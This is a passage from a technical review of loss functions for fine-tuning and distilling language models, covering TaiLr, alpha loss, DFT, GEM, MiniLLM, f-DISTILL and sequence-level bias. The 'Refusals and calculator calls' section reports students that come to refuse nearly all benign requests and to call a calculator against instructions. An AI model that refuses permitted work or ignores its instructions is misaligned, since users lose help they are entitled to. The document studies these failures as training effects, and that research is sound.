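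In effect, training replaces p with a one-hot target that gives the observed token probability 1. For other f-divergences this substitution gives the wrong average. The general push depends on p through a(p/q), so averaging over one-hot targets gives the right result only if a is a straight line. Forward KL is, up to scale, the only f-divergence that meets this condition. With reverse KL the substitution fails completely, because ln p is minus infinity for every token except the observed one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that the term Σ q ln p cannot easily be estimated from a finite sample. Repeated observations of the same prefix would help, but a long prefix seldom occurs twice in a corpus.

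### The complaint about rare and noisy text

Forward KL requires the model to give some probability to every continuation in the training data, including typing errors and summaries that mention facts absent from the article. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model of limited capacity that covers all of these continuations also gives probability to text that nobody would write. The paper illustrates this by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. Minimizing forward KL produced a wide curve with much of its mass in the gap between the two components, while minimizing total variation produced a curve concentrated on the larger component.

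They trace the problem to the gradient for an observed token, −∇q(y)/q(y), which seems to explode when q(y) is small. This overstates the danger, because ∇q(y) shrinks in proportion to q(y). The gradient with respect to the observed token's logit has magnitude 1 − q(y), which never exceeds 1. That magnitude is still ten times larger for a stray token with probability 0.0001 than for a token with probability 0.9, so noisy text has a disproportionate but bounded influence.

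### TaiLr: total variation with a stand-in for the data

Total variation equals 1 − Σ min(p, q). An observed token y therefore contributes the gradient −∇q(y)/p(y) if the model's probability is below the data's, and nothing otherwise. Both the size of this gradient and the choice between the two cases require p(y). Ji and colleagues replace p with a mixture of the one-hot target and the model itself, which gives the observed token probability γ + (1 − γ)q(y). Their loss, TaiLr, is

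−[ q(y) / (γ + (1 − γ) q(y)) ] · ln q(y)

with a stop-gradient on the bracket. The push is the cross-entropy push times the bracket. At γ = 0 the bracket is 1 and the loss is cross-entropy; at γ = 1 the bracket is q(y). The stand-in is never below q(y), so the case in which total variation would stop pushing never arises.

Ji and colleagues justify the one-hot target by proving that its average total variation from the model is an upper bound on the total variation between data and model. However, minimising this bound does not recover the data distribution. Suppose that, after some prefix, the text continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. If the model matches these probabilities, the true total variation is 0 and the bound is 0.42. If the model always predicts A, the bound falls to 0.3 even though the true total variation rises to 0.3.

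Ji and colleagues sampled 10,000 image captions from a known model and trained two new models on them, one with cross-entropy and one with TaiLr. The perplexity of their samples under the known model (lower means more plausible) was 31.64 with cross-entropy and 26.91 with TaiLr, while perplexity on held-out captions was almost the same, 22.64 against 22.42. In practice, small values of γ worked best. On German–English translation, with the best γ around 0.1, TaiLr raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 34.27 to 35.05. On story writing, with γ around 0.00001, it raised Mauve, a measure of similarity to the distribution of human text, from 56.42 to 64.64. At that setting a token with probability 0.001 keeps 99% of its weight, so the loss is cross-entropy with the nearly impossible tokens filtered out.

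### The alpha loss and where it settles

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, weight each token's log-loss by a power of its probability, again under a stop-gradient:

−q(y)^(1−α) · ln q(y)

Cross-entropy is the case α = 1. At α = ½ the weight is √q, which gives GOLD (Pang and He, 2021). When α > 1, the weight grows as the token's probability falls. Verine and colleagues prove that minimising this weighted loss is equivalent to minimising the alpha-divergence from the one-hot target to the model. This follows because, for a one-hot target, the divergence is (q(y)^(1−α) − 1)/(α(α − 1)) and its gradient is −q(y)^(1−α) ∇ln q(y)/α.

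It would be natural to conclude that the loss minimises the alpha-divergence to the data, but it does not. The average push on the logit of v is

p(v) q(v)^(1−α) − q(v) · S, with S = Σ_u p(u) q(u)^(1−α)

Setting this to zero and dividing by q(v) gives p(v) q(v)^(−α) = S for every token, and hence

q(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/α)

When α is below 1, the exponent 1/α is above 1 and the model ends up sharper than the data. This happens because the weighted loss depends on Σ p q^(1−α), whereas the true alpha-divergence depends on Σ p^α q^(1−α). The two agree if we replace p in the second with a distribution proportional to p^(1/α). Minimising the loss therefore minimises an alpha-divergence, but to a sharpened or flattened copy of the data.

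The same calculation works for any weight h(q) on the observed token. At a fixed point, p(v)·h(q(v))/q(v) is the same for every token with nonzero probability under the model. For TaiLr with two tokens, this gives q = ((1 + γ)p − γ)/(1 − γ). This is a special case of the formula that Verine and colleagues derive to show that TaiLr's optimum is not the data distribution. The table applies these results to the prefix that continues with A or B.

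| Loss | Weight on the observed token | Final probabilities of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha loss, α = 2 | 1/q | 0.604, 0.396 |
| Alpha loss, α = 1.4 | q^(−0.4) | 0.647, 0.353 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.700, 0.300 |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | q/(0.1 + 0.9q) | 0.744, 0.256 |
| Alpha loss, α = ½ (GOLD) | √q | 0.845, 0.155 |
| Alpha loss, α = ¼ | q^0.75 | 0.967, 0.033 |
| Limit α → 0 | q | 1, 0 |

A true alpha-divergence would give 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B in every row. The loss used here moves even a model that already matches the data, with an average push of +0.061 on A's logit at α = ½. TaiLr gives B zero probability once γ exceeds 3/7.

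These end points apply to a model that can fit its distribution at each prefix independently and sees many continuations of that prefix. When a prefix has only one continuation, training on any loss in the table eventually gives that continuation probability 1. The distortion matters when the model treats many similar prefixes alike and has to average over their different continuations.

Verine and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Olmo model on story writing and measured precision, the share of generated text that is plausible given the reference text, and recall, the share of the reference text that the model covers. Cross-entropy gave a precision of 81.4 and a recall of 8.9. GOLD raised precision to 99.3 and lowered recall to 0.2, while the alpha loss with α = 1.4 lowered precision to 54.2 and raised recall to 11.9. The direction of both changes agrees with the losses' fixed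 points. TaiLr gave slightly higher precision and recall than cross-entropy, at 83.9 and 9.3, but a lower Mauve score (0.087 against 0.104). Ji and colleagues found the reverse for Mauve on the same dataset with another model.

Sampling at temperature t means raising the model's probabilities to the power 1/t and renormalising. A perfect cross-entropy model sampled at temperature α would therefore produce the same distribution as a perfect model trained with the alpha loss. The argument for training with α above 1 depends on models being imperfect. A softmax leaves a little probability on thousands of unacceptable tokens, and a higher temperature raises all of those probabilities.

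The evidence on programming problems is mixed. For these, Verine and colleagues define precision as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, so a loss can raise recall just by lowering pass@1. Olmo's recall rose from 36.6 with cross-entropy to 46.1 with α = 1.4, but its precision fell from 42.0 to 30.1, so pass@100, the sum of the two, fell from 78.6 to 76.2. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pass@100 rose from 47.8 to 51.6. Verine and colleagues also note that their losses can be less stable than cross-entropy. At α = 1.4, a token with probability one in a million has a weight of about 250.

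### Dynamic fine-tuning

The last row of the table is a method in its own right. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, call it dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) and arrive at it from reinforcement learning. Written as an average over the model's own samples, the cross-entropy gradient is a policy gradient whose reward is 1/q(y) for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Wu and colleagues regard the factor 1/q as a cause of unstable training and poor generalisation, and cancel it by multiplying the loss by q(y):

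−stop-gradient(q(y)) · ln q(y)

DFT is TaiLr at γ = 1. Because q ∇ln q = ∇q, its gradient is that of −q(y), so DFT maximises the average probability of the observed tokens instead of their average log-probability. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be −q ln q, which decreases as q falls from 1/e (about 0.37) to zero, so training would suppress the rarer demonstrated tokens.

With two possible continuations, A and B, DFT's average push on A's logit is q(A)q(B)(p(A) − p(B)), where p is the data distribution and q is the model's. The sign depends only on which continuation is more common in the data, so the model moves towards always predicting the more common one. The factor q(A)q(B) makes the push small when the model gives either continuation a low probability. If p(A) is 0.7 and q(A) is 0.01, the push is about 0.004, whereas cross-entropy would give 0.69. DFT therefore sharpens predictions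 where the model already gives both continuations substantial probability, but barely corrects confident mistakes.

On competition mathematics the gains were large. Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
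| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |

Some of the gain may come from sharpening alone. The scores are averages over 16 answers sampled at temperature 1, where a sharper model makes fewer mistakes. Lowering the temperature of the cross-entropy model would have a similar effect. Weighting by the probability of the whole solution, rather than of each token, left the smallest model at 15.75, close to its starting score.

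The trained models' token probabilities fit the fixed-point analysis. Cross-entropy raised the probabilities of training tokens at all levels, especially the low ones. DFT pushed them towards very high or very low values. The tokens it suppressed were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Such tokens often have several acceptable alternatives, so the observed one need not be the most common.

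DFT reduced performance where the model had to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, the starting accuracy was 31.24%. Training with cross-entropy raised it to 36.62%, while training with DFT instead lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by confidence reinforces predictions to which the model already assigns high probability.

### GEM: flattening instead of sharpening

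Li and colleagues want the opposite of a sharper model. Later training and repeated sampling both benefit from varied outputs, and fine-tuning with cross-entropy tends to reduce variety. Their method, GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), introduces a second distribution c, which maximises the average of ln q plus β times its own entropy. The solution is a sharpened copy of the model, c(v) ∝ q(v)^(1/β), with β between 0 and 1. The model then minimises

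−ln q(y) + Σ_v c(v) ln q(v)

with c held constant. Differentiating gives a push of 1[v = y] − c(v), the cross-entropy push with c in place of q. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model has probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the third token is observed. Cross-entropy pushes the logits by (−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1). At β = 0.7, the value in their experiments, GEM pushes them by about (−0.46, −0.31, +0.83, −0.06), which takes more from the strongest rival and spares the weakest. As β goes to 0, only the strongest rival loses.

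GEM also has a smaller gradient than cross-entropy once the observed token is the most probable one. If that token has probability 0.8 and one other token has the rest, the gradient on the observed token's logit has magnitude 0.20 under cross-entropy and 0.12 under GEM.

The average push is p − c, so training stops when c = p, or equivalently when q ∝ p^β. For the prefix with continuations A and B, q is then 0.644 for A and 0.356 for B. Li and colleagues prove that this distribution also minimises KL(q‖p) − ηH(q), which is reverse KL with a bonus for entropy. Here η = 1/β − 1, or 0.43 in their experiments. They therefore describe GEM as a way to minimise reverse KL without knowing p.

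Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM's gradient is exactly that of β times the cross-entropy of c, the distribution the softmax produces when the model's logits are divided by β. GEM therefore minimises forward KL from the data to a sharpened copy of the model. Reverse KL describes GEM's optimum, but not the path training takes towards it or the compromise that a model of limited capacity would reach. A fully trained GEM model would be equivalent to a cross-entropy model sampled at temperature 1/β, about 1.43. Klypa and Cherednichenko add that fine-tuning stops well before that point, so the two can differ in practice.

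After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs, the entropy of its outputs was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. With 100 attempts per programming problem, the GEM model solved 82.5% of the problems and the cross-entropy model 75.5%. Without repeated sampling, their pass rates were nearly equal, at 32.6% and 32.7%. Fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy. GEM also left the parameters closer to their pretrained values, a difference that a change of sampling temperature could not account for.

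### Comparisons from 2026

DFT and GEM move the model in opposite directions, and each improves on cross-entropy by the measure its designers chose. The widest independent test of weighting by q comes from Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. They compared it with cross-entropy in ten combinations of model and dataset, and it won eight. Six of the ten show the range (average accuracy in per cent):

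| Training data and model | Before training | Cross-entropy | Weight q |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.92 | 16.72 | 32.94 |
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.76 | 23.88 | 37.33 |
| OpenR1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.92 | 19.71 | 39.00 |
| OpenR1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.76 | 40.55 | 32.20 |
| Medical reasoning, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.55 | 47.41 | 38.60 |
| Medical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.48 | 40.36 | 47.42 |

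The medical results partly support the explanation by Wu and colleagues. LLaMA-3.1-8B had much to learn and did better with cross-entropy, while Qwen2.5-7B already scored well and lost less when training ignored surprising tokens. But a smaller Llama model that started at 20.92 also did better with the weight q, scoring 36.47 against 32.99. In mathematics, the same 7-billion-parameter model did better with one loss on NuminaMath and with the other on OpenR1, which Wu and colleagues describe as a better-quality dataset. Better demonstrations leave less reason to reduce the weight of surprising tokens, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained from the weight q on both datasets. No single property of the model or the data predicts which loss will work better.

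Xie and colleagues show that scaling the cross-entropy gradient by a weight h between 0 and 1 is equivalent to training with cross-entropy towards the target h·(one-hot) + (1 − h)·q, where q is the model's current distribution. If h = q(y), the probability the model gives the training token y, and q(y) is tiny, the target is nearly identical to q. The model then learns little from the token, whether it is noise or something the model needs to learn. In their method, the remaining 1 − h of the target comes partly from a teacher's probabilities. This method had the highest average in all ten settings.

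Klypa and Cherednichenko instead give more weight to low-probability tokens. Their loss, TOFU, multiplies GEM's gradient by a factor from focal loss, a method from computer vision. With the focal exponent set to 1, the factor is 1.13 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.19 for one with probability 0.9. They report more diverse outputs at similar quality across several model families.

Other variants keep DFT's conservative updates but limit its side effects. *PriFT* (2026) lists several, including anchored fine-tuning, which adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning weights each token by the model's uncertainty at that prefix, which *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) computes as the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens divided by ln 20. Because this weight does not depend on which token the text contains, the average update with the weight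 held constant is a multiple of p − q, and the fixed point is again the data distribution. Like DFT, the method learns slowly where the model is confident, but a model that has reached probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 will stay there.

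## Sequence-level distillation: when the loss compares whole outputs

A teacher model, unlike a corpus of human text, can assign a probability to any string, including an answer the student has just written. Training can therefore compare the two models' probabilities for whole answers.

### Reverse KL as a reward

For a prompt x, the reverse KL between complete outputs is

KL(q‖p) = E_{y∼q} [ ln q(y | x) − ln p(y | x) ]

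As with a single token, minimising it means maximising the average of a log-ratio reward, here ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x) for a whole answer that the student samples. The first term favours answers that are likely under the teacher. The second favours answers that are unlikely under the student, which discourages it from giving the same answer every time. Since both probabilities are products over tokens, the reward is a sum of log ratios, one per token:

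r_t = ln p(y_t | x, y_{<t}) − ln q(y_t | x, y_{<t})

The score-function gradient multiplies the whole reward by the gradient of ln q(y | x). The log ratios of earlier tokens are already fixed when the student samples token t, so their contribution to that token's update averages to zero. This leaves the reward-to-go, R_t:

−∇KL(q‖p) = E_{y∼q} [ Σ_t R_t ∇ ln q(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ], with R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

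Each token therefore receives credit or blame for everything that follows it. The usual sampled-token form of on-policy distillation keeps only r_t. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) notes that this has the same average effect as a stop-gradient on the prefixes.

### MiniLLM

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained language models with reverse KL and the full reward-to-go. Gu and colleagues chose reverse KL because they expected a small student to do better with a mode-seeking loss. The standard methods at the time approximated forward KL. Word-level distillation matched the teacher's next-token probabilities along human-written answers, and SeqKD (Kim and Rush, 2016) fine-tuned the student on text generated by the teacher.

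The plain policy gradient was noisy, and it also led students to repeat phrases or return empty answers. The empty answers follow from the loss itself. Suppose a student diverges from the teacher by 0.1 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Over a 200-token answer, the divergence is 20 nats. If the teacher returns an empty answer once in a million times, a student that always returns one has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so it has the lower loss even though it is useless.

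Gu and colleagues' remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sum of future log ratios by the number of remaining tokens. Because this replaces a sum with an average, the result no longer follows the gradient of reverse KL. A later paper, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), still describes length-dependent shortcuts that let a student exploit the accumulated rewards without reasoning any better.

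To counter repetition, MiniLLM samples each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. An exact correction for this change in sampling would multiply the probability ratios of all tokens so far, but that product varies greatly between samples. Gu and colleagues keep only the current token's ratio, which biases the gradient estimate but makes it less noisy.

A third technique, single-step decomposition, separates r_t from the later log ratios and computes the average of r_t exactly over the whole vocabulary. This part is the token-level reverse-KL gradient, so MiniLLM's update is ordinary on-policy distillation plus a sampled term for the later log ratios.

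The table shows what happened when Gu and colleagues removed each device from the training of their smallest GPT-2 student. Rouge-L measures overlap with reference answers.

| Training method | Rouge-L on held-out Dolly instructions |
|---|---|
| MiniLLM | 24.6 |
| Without single-step decomposition | 23.7 |
| Without teacher-mixed sampling | 20.4 |
| Without length normalisation | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning on human answers, no teacher | 23.3 |

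Without teacher mixing or length normalisation, the student did worse than one trained without a teacher. Its reverse KL still fell during training, even as its outputs became short, repetitive or meaningless.

With all three techniques, MiniLLM beat the older methods in almost every comparison. Gu and colleagues used about 12,500 instructions with human answers, teachers from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, and students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters. On the Dolly test set, the LLaMA student scored 29.0, compared with 27.5 for SeqKD, 27.4 for word-level distillation and 29.7 for the 13-billion-parameter teacher. On the Unnatural Instructions test set, it outscored the teacher, 40.2 to 38.5. The advantage over the other methods appeared only when the reference answer was longer than five tokens.

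The student's wording also stayed varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 99.0%, compared with 99.5% after plain fine-tuning. This measure does not show whether the student can give several different answers to the same prompt, an ability that Gu and colleagues consider unnecessary for many applications.

MiniLLM differed from its baselines both in the direction of KL and in training on text generated by the student model, so the results cannot show which change helped. The method is now mainly of historical interest, since most current on-policy distillation uses token-level losses.

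### f-DISTILL

At about the same time, *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) argued that neither mode-covering nor mode-seeking is ideal for a small student. Its framework, f-DISTILL, adds two symmetric alternatives, Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation.

No computer can sum over all possible sentences, so each sequence-level divergence has to become a sum of word-level terms. For the two KLs, the chain rule does this exactly. Total variation allows only an upper bound, by the same triangle inequality that links it to DAgger:

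TV(sequences) ≤ ½ E_{y∼p} Σ_t TV_t + ½ E_{y∼q} Σ_t TV_t

Here TV_t is the total variation between the next-word distributions at position t.

Jensen-Shannon divergence also decomposes exactly if the midpoint is weighted correctly. At each word, the midpoint of the two sequence distributions weights each model's next-word distribution in proportion to the probability that model gives the prefix, rather than equally. If the student makes a prefix nine times as likely as the teacher does, the correct mixture is 90% student and 10% teacher. After publishing their paper, Wen and colleagues reported that their code had used equal weights throughout.

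Using equal weights by mistake may have helped. Sequence-level Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, so over 100 words it averages less than 0.007 per word. On a long student-written prefix, the correct midpoint is often almost identical to the student, so the loss there is close to zero. With equal weights, the loss stays substantial at each position.

Wen and colleagues also approximate each average using one sampled sequence. They generate the teacher's sequences once, before training, which more than doubled the speed with little effect on quality. To avoid reinforcement learning, they place a stop-gradient on the student's sampling, so f-DISTILL updates the student with token-level gradients even though it starts from sequence-level divergences.

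The experiments covered text generation from data records (DART), one-sentence news summarization (XSum), English–Romanian translation and everyday dialogue. Every distilled student in the table started from the same preliminary distillation.

| Method | DART, BLEU-4 | XSum, ROUGE-L | Translation, BLEU-4 | Dialogue, BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 48.56 | 37.18 | 25.82 | 11.67 |
| No distillation | 43.12 | 24.40 | 19.90 | 10.23 |
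| SeqKD | 45.54 | 32.34 | 21.20 | 10.85 |
| Forward KL | 46.24 | 33.71 | 21.45 | 9.81 |
| Reverse KL | 45.63 | 33.92 | 20.46 | 10.48 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 46.85 | 34.03 | 21.91 | 11.55 |
| Total variation | 46.95 | 34.10 | 21.73 | 11.39 |

The symmetric losses rank first and second among the students in every column. Forward KL did better than reverse KL in translation but worse in dialogue. Wen and colleagues relate this to how many acceptable outputs each task has. When they sampled five teacher outputs per input, 81% of the two-word sequences were distinct in dialogue but only 23% in translation. In dialogue, the reverse-KL student wrote text that was more probable under the teacher, while the forward-KL student gave more probability to the teacher's own text, as expected if reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mode-covering.

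Five annotators also rated 50 DART outputs per method on a five-point scale. Total variation led to less hallucination than SeqKD (1.45 against 1.67) and less missing information (1.57 against 1.77). Fluency did not differ significantly.

However, the training sequences varied along with the divergence. Forward KL used only teacher-written sequences, reverse KL used only student-written ones, and the symmetric losses used both, so the mixture of prefixes could account for part of the symmetric losses' lead. Wen and colleagues also did not report results over repeated runs, and some of the differences are small.

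### The bias towards future agreement

A later analysis by Strauss and colleagues explains what the stop-gradient removes. Let K(s) be the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's continuations of a prefix s, and let K(s, v) be the same quantity after adding token v. The chain rule gives

K(s) = Σ_v q(v | s) · [ ln( q(v | s)/p(v | s) ) + K(s, v) ]

Changing a logit at s affects only the probabilities q(v | s). Differentiating with respect to the logit of v and reversing the sign gives the push

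push(v) = q(v | s) · [ ln( p(v | s)/q(v | s) ) − K(s, v) + K(s) ]

multiplied by the probability that the student reaches s. The term −K(s, v) is absent from token-level reverse KL. It raises the logits of tokens after which the two models already agree, whether or not the teacher would choose those tokens. Strauss and colleagues call this the future agreement bias.

They also prove that the push is exactly the token-level reverse-KL push towards a different teacher:

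p̃(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · exp(−K(s, v))

This tilted teacher depends on the student and changes as the student learns. In the earlier example, the teacher ends its answer immediately with probability one in a million. No tokens follow on which the models could differ, so K is 0, whereas continuing leads to a K of about 20. The tilted teacher therefore gives the empty answer a probability of 99.8%. Length normalisation reduces the 20 to about 0.1, which returns the probability of the empty answer to about one in a million. The same bias favours repetition, because both models tend to continue a repeated phrase in the same way.

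The tilt also affects the order in which positions are learned. Even if the student's next-token distribution at s already equals the teacher's, the gradient at s is nonzero unless K(s, v) is the same for every token v. Early positions may therefore settle only after later ones do. Token-level training treats each position separately and usually learns early positions sooner, because the student reaches their prefixes more often.

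### The binary-tree task

Strauss and colleagues construct a task in which the bias is very harmful. The model starts at the root of a binary tree of depth L and chooses A (left) or B (right) at each step. Only the path A, A, …, A is correct. The teacher chooses A with probability 1 − e^(−L) at the root and everywhere in the left half of the tree. In the right half, where every path is wrong, it chooses at random. The student initially chooses at random everywhere, so it already matches the teacher after a first B.

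With L = 10, the teacher's log-odds for A at the root are about 10. Nine choices follow A, each with a reverse KL of 4.3 between a fair coin and an almost certain A, so K is about 38.8 after A and 0 after B. The tilted teacher's log-odds for A are then 10 − 38.8 = −28.8, so the target at the root changes from almost certainly A to almost certainly B.

One sequence-level step with step size 1 lowers the student's probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.0000006. Recovery is slow because the student now almost never enters the left half, which makes the updates there tiny, and because the update at the root is also proportional to the probability of A. Even if the student followed the teacher perfectly after A, the log-odds at the root would rise by only about 0.00003 in the next step. By contrast, one step of token-level reverse KL raises the probability of A to 0.993, and one step of forward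 KL raises it to 0.73.

The general theorem assumes that the student's logits are free parameters and that it follows exact gradients. For sufficiently deep trees, sequence-level training needs exp(Ω(L²)) updates, while token-level training needs only O(L ln L) under forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon. For L = 40, step size 1 and a target success rate of 90%, the explicit bounds give fewer than 10,000 updates for token-level training and more than 10^43 for sequence-level training.

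A transformer trained on a tree of depth 15 showed a milder version of the same pattern. Under the sequence-level loss, it first put nearly all its probability on B at the root and corrected this only after matching the teacher at later positions. Under the token-level losses, it quickly reached the teacher's success rate.

### Refusals and calculator calls

Refusals resemble the right half of the tree because they are short and formulaic, while helpful answers can continue in many ways. To test for the bias in language models, Strauss and colleagues took 6,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, half harmful and half benign. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on its own answers. Its teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, refused 17.5% of the benign requests.

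Under sequence-level reverse KL, the student came to refuse nearly all requests, both benign and harmful. With token-level forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon, its refusal rates moved towards the teacher's, falling on benign requests and rising on harmful ones. The results were consistent over three seeds, and sequence-level training also caused over-refusal with a pair of Gemma 3 models.

A small difference in later divergence can have this effect. Suppose that the first token decides between refusing and helping, and that the later divergence is 5 nats greater for a helpful answer than for a refusal. Over a few hundred tokens, that is a very small difference per token, but tilting raises the teacher's refusal rate from 17.5% to 97%.

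The bias helps when the formulaic response is the better one. In another experiment, the same Qwen3 models could solve arithmetic problems themselves or call a calculator. They were instructed to prefer solving directly, and the teacher called the calculator in only 7.2% of its outputs. Once a call has begun, the teacher and student both copy the expression from the problem, so their continuations agree. Sequence-level training led the student to call the calculator for nearly every problem, and its accuracy became almost perfect, higher than the teacher's. Students trained with token-level losses called it less often and were much less accurate.

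Strauss and colleagues prove a matching result for a tree in which every path that starts with B is also correct. Sequence-level training then succeeds after one update, while the token-level losses take longer to learn the path the teacher prefers. The advantage is temporary. The sequence-level loss reaches its minimum only when the student matches the teacher, so the student must eventually move back to A, and its success rate can drop on the way.

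The calculator experiment illustrates that matching a teacher and doing well at a task are separate goals. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove a converse result, that a step towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Suppose there are three possible answers, one excellent, one mediocre and one bad, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A student that gives them with probabilities (0.05, 0.80, 0.15) has an average reward of 0.45, and a teacher with (0.60, 0.001, 0.399) has 0.60. A reverse-KL step mainly removes probability from the mediocre answer, which the teacher almost never gives, and renormalising raises the probabilities of both the excellent and the bad answers. A natural-gradient step, which corrects for the geometry of the softmax, gives about (0.10, 0.64, 0.26) at a step size of 0.1. The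 average reward falls to 0.42, although continued training would raise it to the teacher's 0.60.

### When the student cannot match the teacher

In the tree task the student can represent the teacher exactly, so the tilt disappears as K shrinks to zero, and both kinds of training end at the same point. If the student lacks the capacity to match the teacher, some of the tilt remains. Suppose the teacher chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the student can match the teacher perfectly after B but remains 3 nats away after A. Token-level reverse KL still leads the student to choose A 90% of the time. Sequence-level reverse KL reduces this to 31%, because A leads to text that the student cannot write as the teacher would. This shift improves the student's task performance if its failures after A are severe, but hurts it if even an imperfect continuation of A is better than B.

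Agrawal and colleagues prove that token-level training can perform worse than training on the full sequence-level gradient. They split the full gradient into a local term for the current token and a future term for the disagreement that follows. In a two-step task with three actions and a student controlled by only two parameters, training on the local term alone leads to an average reward of 1/3, while training on the full gradient from the same starting point leads to 2/5.

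Agrawal and colleagues study self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution. Existing self-distillation methods keep only the local term of the gradient. Their method, DistIL, restores the future term and replaces reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon with forward cross-entropy at student-written prefixes. With Qwen3-8B, DistIL generally outperformed a reverse-KL self-distillation method on questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Because DistIL changes both the divergence and the gradient, its lead can't be attributed to the future term alone.

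## Token-level distillation: which divergence teaches unlikely tokens

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues gave token-level distillation its general form, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (ICLR 2024). The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, and training minimises

E_{y∼q} [ Σ_t D( p(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ q(· | x, y_{<t}) ) ]

with a stop-gradient on the sampling of y. D can be forward KL, reverse KL, the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence or any other divergence. Another setting fixes the share of training answers that the student writes, and the rest come from a fixed dataset. If that share is zero and D is forward KL, GKD reduces to the older word-level distillation.

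A student that can match its teacher under any of these divergences can still take far longer to do so under some than under others, especially for tokens that the teacher uses but the student almost never does.

### Gradients that vanish far from the teacher

Strauss and colleagues measure the gradient at a prefix by adding up the absolute sizes of the pushes on all the logits. From the common gradient formula, this sum is

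Σ_v |push(v)| = E_{v∼q} | a(r_v) − average of a(r) under q |

multiplied by the probability that the student writes the prefix. For forward KL each push is p − q, so the sum is exactly twice the total variation between teacher and student. It reaches zero only when the two distributions match.

For reverse KL, the sum measures how much ln r varies among the tokens that the student would sample. If the student puts nearly all its probability on one token, ln r hardly varies among its samples, however little probability the teacher gives that token. Strauss and colleagues prove that the reverse-KL gradient can be arbitrarily close to zero while total variation is arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1. The same holds for Jensen-Shannon, which uses the midpoint in place of the teacher. The small gradient also makes it hard for reverse KL to raise the entropy of an overconfident student.

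Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and the teacher gives B a probability of 0.999 while the student gives it 0.000001. The gradient with respect to B's logit has magnitude 0.999 under forward KL, 0.00002 under reverse KL and 0.000007 under Jensen-Shannon.

A divergence has this weakness unless its a grows at least in proportion to the ratio p(v)/q(v), because the push is close to q(v)·a(p(v)/q(v)) when q(v) is tiny. Forward KL just meets this condition, since a(r) = r. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon fail it because their a grows only logarithmically. For the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence with weight λ on the teacher, a(r) = (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ + λr), which is nearly linear while r is well below 1/λ and logarithmic beyond that. A small λ therefore makes the loss behave like forward KL for moderate ratios, but not for the extreme ratios of tokens to which the student gives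 almost no probability.

### Steps needed to learn an unlikely token

A small gradient at one point doesn't prove that training is slow, because the student might soon move somewhere with a larger gradient. Strauss and colleagues therefore bound the number of updates. They assume that the logits are free parameters, that the step size is at most 1 and that the student keeps reaching the prefix. Let q₀ be the student's initial probability for a token that the teacher favours, and V the size of the vocabulary. To bring the token close to the teacher's probability, the student needs

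- O( ln(1/q₀) ) updates under forward KL or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL;
- at least Ω( q₀^(−1/(1 + ln(V − 1))) / ln(1/q₀) ) updates under reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon.

The lower bound also applies to sequence-level reverse KL. With two tokens the exponent is −1, so the number of updates grows almost in proportion to 1/q₀. The table gives the number of steps of size 1 the student needs to raise B's probability above one half when the teacher gives B a probability of 0.9.

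| Loss | B starts at one in a thousand | B starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 5 | 8 |
| Equal mixture of the two KLs | 7 | 15 |
| Reverse KL | about 65 | about 33,000 |
| Jensen-Shannon | about 190 | about 80,000 |

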